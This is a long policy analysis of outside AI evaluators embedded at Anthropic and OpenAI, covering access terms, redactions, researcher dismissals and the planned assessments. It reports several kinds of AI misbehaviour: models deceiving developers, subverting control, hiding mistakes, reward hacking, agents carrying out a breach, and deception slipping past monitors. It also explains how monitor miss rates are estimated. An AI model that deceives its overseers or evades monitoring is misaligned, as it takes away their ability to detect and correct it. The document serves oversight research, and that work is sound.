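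The mention of training matters most for evidence of misalignment. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning happened during training, and so did the first notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other. An evaluator with the access Amodei described might have found either.

Anthropic made its commitment without waiting for other companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent, but a promise in a chief executive's essay binds a company less firmly than a contract or a law.

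Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Going by Anthropic's description, this promise is much vaguer than Amodei's. A company could probably keep it by giving an evaluator API access for ten business days, which is what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing a share sale has a reason to look well supervised, but a bad finding would also do it more damage.

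### The terms of 15 October

When Anthropic published its terms on 15 October, six METR employees had started work with company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. That is a sensible standard, though it means METR might also miss anything the risk team cannot see.

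METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes as covering certain sensitive findings. This is an improvement on METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval.

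The terms also include rules on independence. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally.

Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Readers therefore need to know which terms applied when an outside evaluator examined an Anthropic model.

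Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute or training, is commercially sensitive. It aims to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. How much the public learns then depends on what is redacted.

### Three publications with different access

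METR published three reviews or assessments of Anthropic within three weeks of the announcement. They differed in how much METR had seen and how much control Anthropic had over the text.

| Publication | Subject | What METR had | Anthropic's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of 20 October | The misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | The company's report alone | Could veto publication |
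| Assessment of 5 November | How fast Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of that is due to AI | More than eleven weeks inside, with interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information |
| Companion review of 5 November | The August risk report's section on automated research | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

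The two November publications are about the speed of research, but they are relevant here because they show how much of what METR saw inside a company reached the public.

Only the October review concerned misalignment, and METR had the least evidence and the least control for that one. It appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so readers could easily assume, wrongly, that METR's staff had checked the misalignment claims from inside. METR had only the company's report, so it could find weak arguments and missing explanations, but it had no records to check for incidents the report had left out. The veto also makes a published review less reassuring, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a much harsher one.

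The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report covered February to July, and Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July.

METR had worked with more evidence a year earlier. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own alignment stress-testing team, and sample data from its alignment assessments. METR also sent a questionnaire and interviewed key employees. It asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that staff had seen in early snapshots of the model, about training pressures that might make the chain of thought harder to monitor, and about whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report.

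Anthropic fixed some of the problems METR raised before the review was published. An earlier draft listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine, partly because of these fixes. METR still thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but it considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. For its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March 2026, METR again received an unredacted version and other materials.

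So evaluators can see private evidence about misalignment without working in a company's offices, but the company has to share it with them. In October 2026, METR had only the report.

### Eleven weeks of evidence on research speed

Far more work went into the assessment of research speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

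*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and the date on which each model became available to most employees. Such dates would also be useful in a misalignment investigation, because they show how long staff had used a model before anyone outside knew about it. METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

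The work began a month before Amodei's essay, so it may not have followed the October terms in every respect.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. The main public evidence was a composite of many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

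METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

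This was a sharp change from METR's earlier work. In the 2025 sabotage review, METR described Anthropic's redactions as relatively small and thought they struck a reasonable balance between competition and transparency. In the report on four companies, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

The difference in subject probably explains much of the change. A competitor would want evidence about what makes research faster much more than evidence that a model lied to its user. The November redactions are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would remove as much from a report on misalignment. But if they were made under the October terms, they show that a company allowed to make "narrow" redactions can remove most of what matters when the subject is sensitive.

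The assessment was still worth publishing. *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Deccan Chronicle, called the findings significant because details about the technology and its risks had come mainly from AI companies. Readers now have an outside estimate, a rough account of its uncertainty, and a list of what is missing. But they cannot make an informed case against METR's conclusions without seeing the redacted evidence, because METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

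The summary above Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives only the doubling, leaving out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### A factor of two, in public and in private

The companion review compared Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

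METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The number matters because Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

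A reader of the public sentence, which said "not yet", would hardly have guessed that the chance of the true value being over the threshold was close to even. Suppose the estimate is 1.97, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.3, which is an invented but fairly modest figure. The threshold of two is then only a tenth of a standard error away, and the chance that the true value exceeds it is about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower this chance somewhat.

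Anthropic's sentence was defensible because its central estimate was below two. But a public report can leave out what a regulator would most want to know without anyone lying. A halt trigger would strengthen the temptation to leave it out, because a company could keep training at 1.97 but not at 2.03. Similarly, if a misalignment rule halted deployment when a model cheated in more than 5% of runs, a company with an uncertain estimate of 4.9% could truthfully report that it was under the limit.

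METR could find the gap only because it had read both the public and private versions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, praises the company for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, and finds the August report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. Checking that assumption is probably the most useful thing an embedded evaluator can do. METR checked it for the section on automated research and found the public wording less informative than the private wording. For misalignment, METR had no other company records to compare with the report in its October review.

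The check also came late. The public learned about the private wording on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August. That delay would matter a great deal if the threshold were meant to stop something.

### Can METR act as a check on Anthropic?

Gyges answered no four days after Amodei's essay. Part of the argument concerns METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

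Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, and this access can be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which had received money from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

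METR's record partly answers doubts about its independence. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the text. In November it disputed the company's position on the early warning threshold and drew attention to the redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

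An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would probably not have published these things. But in the sabotage reviews of October 2025 and March 2026, and again in November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. That may have been correct, but it means METR's independence has not yet been tested by a finding that would delay Anthropic's training by months and cost its investors a great deal of money. The link to Anthropic's investors matters little while METR's reports only embarrass the company, but it would matter much more under a halt trigger. Gyges's suggestion that an accounting firm publicly review METR's conflicts of interest would be cheap and is worth adopting.

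The objection that METR has too few people is less convincing. METR has about 35 employees, of whom Gyges thinks only a few evaluate models, and Anthropic has thousands. But evaluators can learn a lot from a well-chosen sample, as the three investigators at OpenAI did in six days. If five companies each had four investigations a year as large as the one at Anthropic, which took 28 person-weeks, the total would be 560 person-weeks, or a year's work for about a dozen people. METR could plausibly hire enough people for that. It could not watch everything that happens inside five companies, and nobody should describe occasional investigations as continuous supervision.

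Gyges ranks the complaint about revocable access last in importance, but under a halt trigger it would probably matter most. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Gyges notes that Anthropic could have given an auditor legally enforceable powers beyond the right to publish, but did not.

Anthropic has already made something like a small withdrawal. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not reached any conclusion about the split, so there is no evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the check was close to the job Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators for, since a company that promises to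 slow down and work on safety would need someone to verify where its computing power goes.

Readers know about the dropped check because METR was free to report it. That freedom gives some protection, since a company that expelled its evaluators would have to explain itself publicly. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and an evaluator that knows this may soften its criticism without being asked. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since proposed principles for legislation. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove part of this pressure.

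### Auditing without a standard

Even a fully independent evaluator with permanent access would need to know what to check. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against established rules. Cotra argued in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature because no such rules exist for the risk of losing control of AI. No company makes public safety claims that cover all the important questions.

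Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses and publish the evidence for and against them. Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluators' honesty, but not their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra thought the report on the Hugging Face breach came fairly close to this, even though the investigators did not share their prompts or code. A careful reader could interpret it about as well as Cotra could.

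By that standard the November assessment fell well short, as METR more or less acknowledged when it wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR was not at fault, and Cotra had accepted that redactions would sometimes prevent full transparency. But the case shows that deeper access can make the problem worse, because a company can remove more of an evaluator's argument when more of it rests on private records.

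How much this matters depends on the kind of question. If a rule set a clear limit and everyone agreed on how to measure it, an evaluator could read the private records and certify whether the company had exceeded it. Readers would need to trust the evaluator's honesty and competence, as they do with financial accounts. The speed of research was a different kind of question, because people drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Misalignment is currently closer to that kind of question. Because the British institute had published its rates, its settings and excerpts from the model's reasoning, readers could usefully disagree with it about whether Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning.

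Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of this access useful. EconoTimes reports part of an answer from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, who holds that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR's assessment of research speed was hard to repeat because it relied on interviews and company records, and METR had not run its own tests on the unreleased models. Another evaluator could check the work only if Anthropic gave it access too.

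### Trade secrets

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's responsible scaling policy, acknowledged that its redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

The reason for the redactions is a good one in this case. If faster AI development is dangerous, as Amodei argues, publishing a guide to it would add to the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company removed only what safety required. The argument about misuse is easier to accept for details such as the weaknesses of a filter against biological weapons, because publishing them would help attackers and few readers need them.

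Anthropic could reduce the harm of secrecy without publishing the secrets. In 2025 it asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions. METR judged their scope, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with the company. Anthropic could make this review a standard part of every report. It could also let a second evaluator or a government institute read the full version and state whether it agreed, which would test METR's judgment as well as the company's.

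Secrets about training are the most likely to limit what the public can learn about misalignment. The small redactions that METR accepted in 2025 covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models and how successive models differ. An investigator looking for the cause of a model's misbehaviour would need records of the same things. A company would probably let the public read that a model had sabotaged its work, but it might redact an explanation of how training had produced the sabotage. An embedded evaluator could at least read the records and, if its agreement with the company allowed, tell a regulator whether the company's fix addressed the cause.

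## OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers and its contracts with outside assessors

Outside evaluators who can read a company's records usually still need its staff to tell them which ones matter. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Five weeks after they published their report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, on narrower terms than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

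### The dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. OpenAI dismissed the researchers over confidential information they had allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

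All three had worked for outside evaluators or closely with them. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research in 2023 and took part in the breach investigation with Korbak. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes an internal memo that OpenAI says it circulated on 7 October. In it, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published those recommendations the next day in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let safety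 staff continue talking openly with outside organisations.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (9 October 2026) quotes OpenAI's public finding that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

### Where the accounts conflict

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that the company's complaint was partly about contact with evaluators. OpenAI did not disclose what the information was or who received it.

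The researchers each describe a different reason for their dismissal:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in conversation and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He got no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies this. He was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and says that senior staff supported the work and that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
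- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three researchers deny being the source for an article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra models, which supposedly made the models harder to monitor.

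The two sides agree on some of the facts. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had the job of dealing with METR. By their own accounts, Balesni shared edited material with outsiders and Wang opened a message she should not have seen. Both sides also say publicly that they want outside evaluators inside the company.

They disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the breach investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on. Both could be partly right. An employee might share something that a general confidentiality rule prohibited but sincerely believe that an unusual assignment allowed it. OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the rules that applied in August.

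METR presumably knows what Korbak told its staff, but it declined to comment on the dismissals. One possible reason is that it had been in talks with OpenAI about further access in late September, so it would have been commenting on a company whose permission it needed.

### Why evaluators need insiders

An evaluator can request a record only after learning that it exists. No outsider would have thought to ask Google for records of the small training run that accidentally applied a penalty to the model's reasoning, but the staff who worked on it knew about it. The investigators at OpenAI read transcripts and also spoke at length with its researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said such conversations "help you find your blind spots" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

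An invented example gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a company has done 400 training runs, one of which taught a model to hide its mistakes, and an evaluator has time to examine 20. Choosing at random, the evaluator has a 5% chance of examining the right one. If an employee can narrow the search to 40 runs, the chance rises to 50%. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that some employee gives this advice. The evaluator's overall chance is

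0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%.

If staff become more cautious and the chance of getting advice falls to 20%, the evaluator's chance falls to 14%, even though the company has withdrawn no documents.

The dismissals probably make such advice rarer, whoever was right about the rules. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations are safe, and the easiest precaution is to tell evaluators less than the rules allow. So far the evidence for this comes mainly from Korbak and colleagues, who are not neutral and who say their former coworkers are afraid to speak. People still working at OpenAI have an obvious reason not to confirm it publicly.

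OpenAI also lost some of the people an evaluator would most want to talk to. Korbak had investigated why the Astra models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. An evaluator could still ask the remaining staff or read the files, but would have to work out which parts of the work Korbak had considered important.

The company can reasonably argue that if it cannot trust its staff to keep trade secrets from evaluators, it will be more reluctant to let evaluators in at all. Firm rules could therefore make conversations between staff and evaluators easier, provided everyone knows them in advance. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would require very little of the company. Whistleblower law may help an employee who wants to report a serious danger, but most useful advice to evaluators is more ordinary, such as a suggestion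 to look at a different set of logs.

### The argument over what evaluators may publish

During the same weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating with evaluators over publication. Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

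The companies' positions were changing quickly. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), a summary of the Reuters report, both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later it published terms that gave METR the right to publish without a veto.

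Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms that were still learning how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large.

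The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed two precautions, both of which would affect what evaluators could learn:

- Company employees might observe the evaluators at work. This would make it harder to remove documents, but a researcher with doubts about a training run would be less likely to mention them in front of an observer.
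- Evaluators embedded at one company might have to stay away from others for as long as they were there. A small organisation such as METR would need separate teams for each company, and fewer people would be able to compare what they had seen at two of them.

A third person, who knew about the companies' earlier dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property. This overlap is probably the hardest part of the dispute to resolve, because both sides can be sincere.

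### Four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting the internals of AI models, on 16 November. OpenAI says that, depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can use some of the same resources as its own researchers, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

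| Assessor | Question | Access | Extent | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, some staff | Six people for four months | The public, in two reports that OpenAI can ask to redact |
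| METR | How do models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase | The public, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December | The public, for released models only. A board committee gets the full version |
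| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

At the beginning of the year, outsiders had seen little of the training data or internals of closed models. The November agreements are therefore real progress, even where they give access to only some of this material.

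OpenAI's protocols also govern disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods, presumably to keep evaluators from taking secrets to a rival, and "responsible disclosure periods". Delaying publication is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but it would be harder to justify for evidence that a model had deceived its developer, especially if a regulator needed that evidence before training continued.

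### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot is about subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. If six people work full-time for four months, the pilot will take about 100 person-weeks, more than three times what METR spent on research speed at Anthropic. They will test four claims:

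1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

One report covers the first claim, and the second covers the other three. Both will describe Apollo's methods and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

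Outsiders have been least able to check the claim about training. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach, for instance, could not check OpenAI's analysis of its training. Apollo will have training data, checkpoints and records of changes to training. Its earlier joint work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what a user asks as reinforcement learning goes on, so its staff have some idea of what to look for.

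The third claim will be difficult to establish because much of the evidence consists of behaviour that OpenAI's own monitors flagged. If a monitor failed to recognise subversion, Apollo might not receive the transcript. The fourth claim, about whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning, is meant to cover that possibility. A clean result on the third claim would be weak evidence if Apollo found that OpenAI would not detect the reasoning.

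### The attestation rule

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

An engineer might tell Apollo that, for one week, OpenAI's software accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its errors. Apollo could look for the reward settings from that week and publish what it found. Without access to them, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI did, Apollo could publish with better evidence than one person's memory, but if OpenAI refused, readers would learn only that it had declined to attest to something.

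The rule has some merits. Employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a company has a fair interest in keeping casual remarks from being published as fact. Others can also hold the company accountable for a formal statement that turns out to be false.

Readers will find OpenAI's refusals hard to interpret. If OpenAI refused only when a statement was damaging, readers could infer from any refusal that the statement was damaging. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to refuse some harmless requests too, and it could truthfully cite confidentiality in both cases. Independent proof is possible only where Apollo can get the relevant records, and OpenAI decides which records Apollo gets.

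The request itself could also expose the employee. If only four engineers knew about the reward settings, OpenAI could make a good guess at who had talked. Apollo can speak freely only with employees on a list that OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. After the October dismissals, an engineer who was not on the list would need to trust the company a good deal to come forward. OpenAI could reduce this problem by promising not to try to identify the source of a request, and by letting its board's safety committee handle attestations instead of the managers whose work is in question.

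Apollo's other publication terms are better than those in the standard contracts for pre-release tests, which require OpenAI's written approval of the text. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls this right to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency".

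### METR and the largest training run

Among the four assessments, METR's gives outsiders the closest view to that of a developer's staff. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, subject to agreed limits on access and resources. It can search the transcripts, study what it finds and run experiments to see whether a checkpoint repeats the behaviour.

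The combination of raw transcripts with monitoring records is especially useful, because it allows METR to estimate how much the monitors miss. For example, suppose METR reads a random sample of transcripts and finds 40 serious cases of deception, of which OpenAI's monitors had already flagged 30. The monitors would seem to catch about three quarters. If they flagged 3,000 such cases in the whole run, the true total would be about

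3,000 × 40/30 = 4,000.

The real total might be higher, since a deception that fools the monitors may also fool METR. But even a rough estimate of the missed cases would improve on METR's June review, which had to rely on OpenAI's record of reporting incidents.

METR still sees much less than an employee does. The first phase covers a single training run and excludes abandoned experiments, models in other runs and most internal use. The items that OpenAI lists do not include the reward settings, where Google's accident occurred. A company that knows which run outsiders will examine can also take more care over that run. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the run at random after training has finished.

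METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, in which METR would again stress-test OpenAI's monitors. This would test whether the monitors can catch misbehaviour planned by METR, unlike the search through the training run, which is for misbehaviour nobody planned.

### Transluce and Goodfire

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, sets out the most restrictive publication term of the four. Transluce can test at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it cannot publish any results about these internal models. One of them ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not publish that finding.

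The complete version of the report goes to the directors on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. It is one of the bodies that the dismissed researchers addressed. The committee could make good use of the report if it were willing to act, but regulators and rival companies would have no way to know what was in it.

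The remaining terms protect Transluce's independence fairly well. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who come on site. Transluce can request more access during the six weeks, and will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. If OpenAI's executives cannot settle a dispute over access or redactions, Transluce can take it to the board committee. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, apart from redactions and the ban on discussing internal models.

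Transluce's assignment is to check OpenAI's tests, not to look for misalignment directly. This could still be very useful. Outsiders read hundreds of pages of developers' own test results every year, and an assessor who had seen the transcripts could tell them whether a low rate of deception meant that the model was honest or that the test was easy to pass.

Goodfire's work will probably contribute least to public evidence. Its researchers will study model internals to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its findings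 can replace OpenAI's own reports only if Goodfire or OpenAI chooses to publish them.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, soon after Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing access, Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Evaluators would have "employee-like access", with desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Within a week, a group of experts backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, responded with conditions for embedding evaluators at the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

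OpenAI's next announcement, on 22 September, was already vaguer. Outside groups would assess models during training and might come into OpenAI's offices for the most sensitive work. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the announcement named no partner and set no terms of access. It came more than a week before the dismissals became public, so the dismissals probably don't fully explain the narrower terms in November. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with METR, which did not happen. They had also feared much more limited access and scope, which is closer to what followed.

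The critics compare the November terms with the word "employee" in Altman's promise. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. An employee can read a colleague's offhand complaint about a strange result and ask about it. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

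Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

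The critics are right that a person with a list of approved colleagues and one assigned topic does not have employee-like access. OpenAI's defence is stronger on substance, because METR may learn more about what went wrong in a large training run from samples of transcripts than from access to the office and Slack. The missing access matters most for problems that nobody has thought to include in an assessor's assignment.

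The first public complaint from inside the programme came less than three weeks after the announcement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to the article, Apollo had already judged the terms below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive result.

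If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could still disprove its first claim by finding a single case of training that rewarded subversion, but it could not confirm the claim because most of the training would remain unexamined. Meinke was able to give this description publicly during the pilot, so the right to describe the pilot's limits has already been of some use. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but they have not yet agreed on the details.

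## Whether a halt rule would close the door, and what law can compel

Apollo and METR work inside OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies invited them. Their findings can embarrass a company or change its plans, but no outside finding automatically stops a model's training. If one could, companies would risk much more by inviting evaluators, and they might stop.

### When refusing pays

Let *a* be the company's gain from admitting evaluators, *r* the penalty for refusing them, *d* the chance that they discover something that triggers a halt, and *h* the cost of the halt. The company does better by admitting them if

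*a* + *r* > *dh*.

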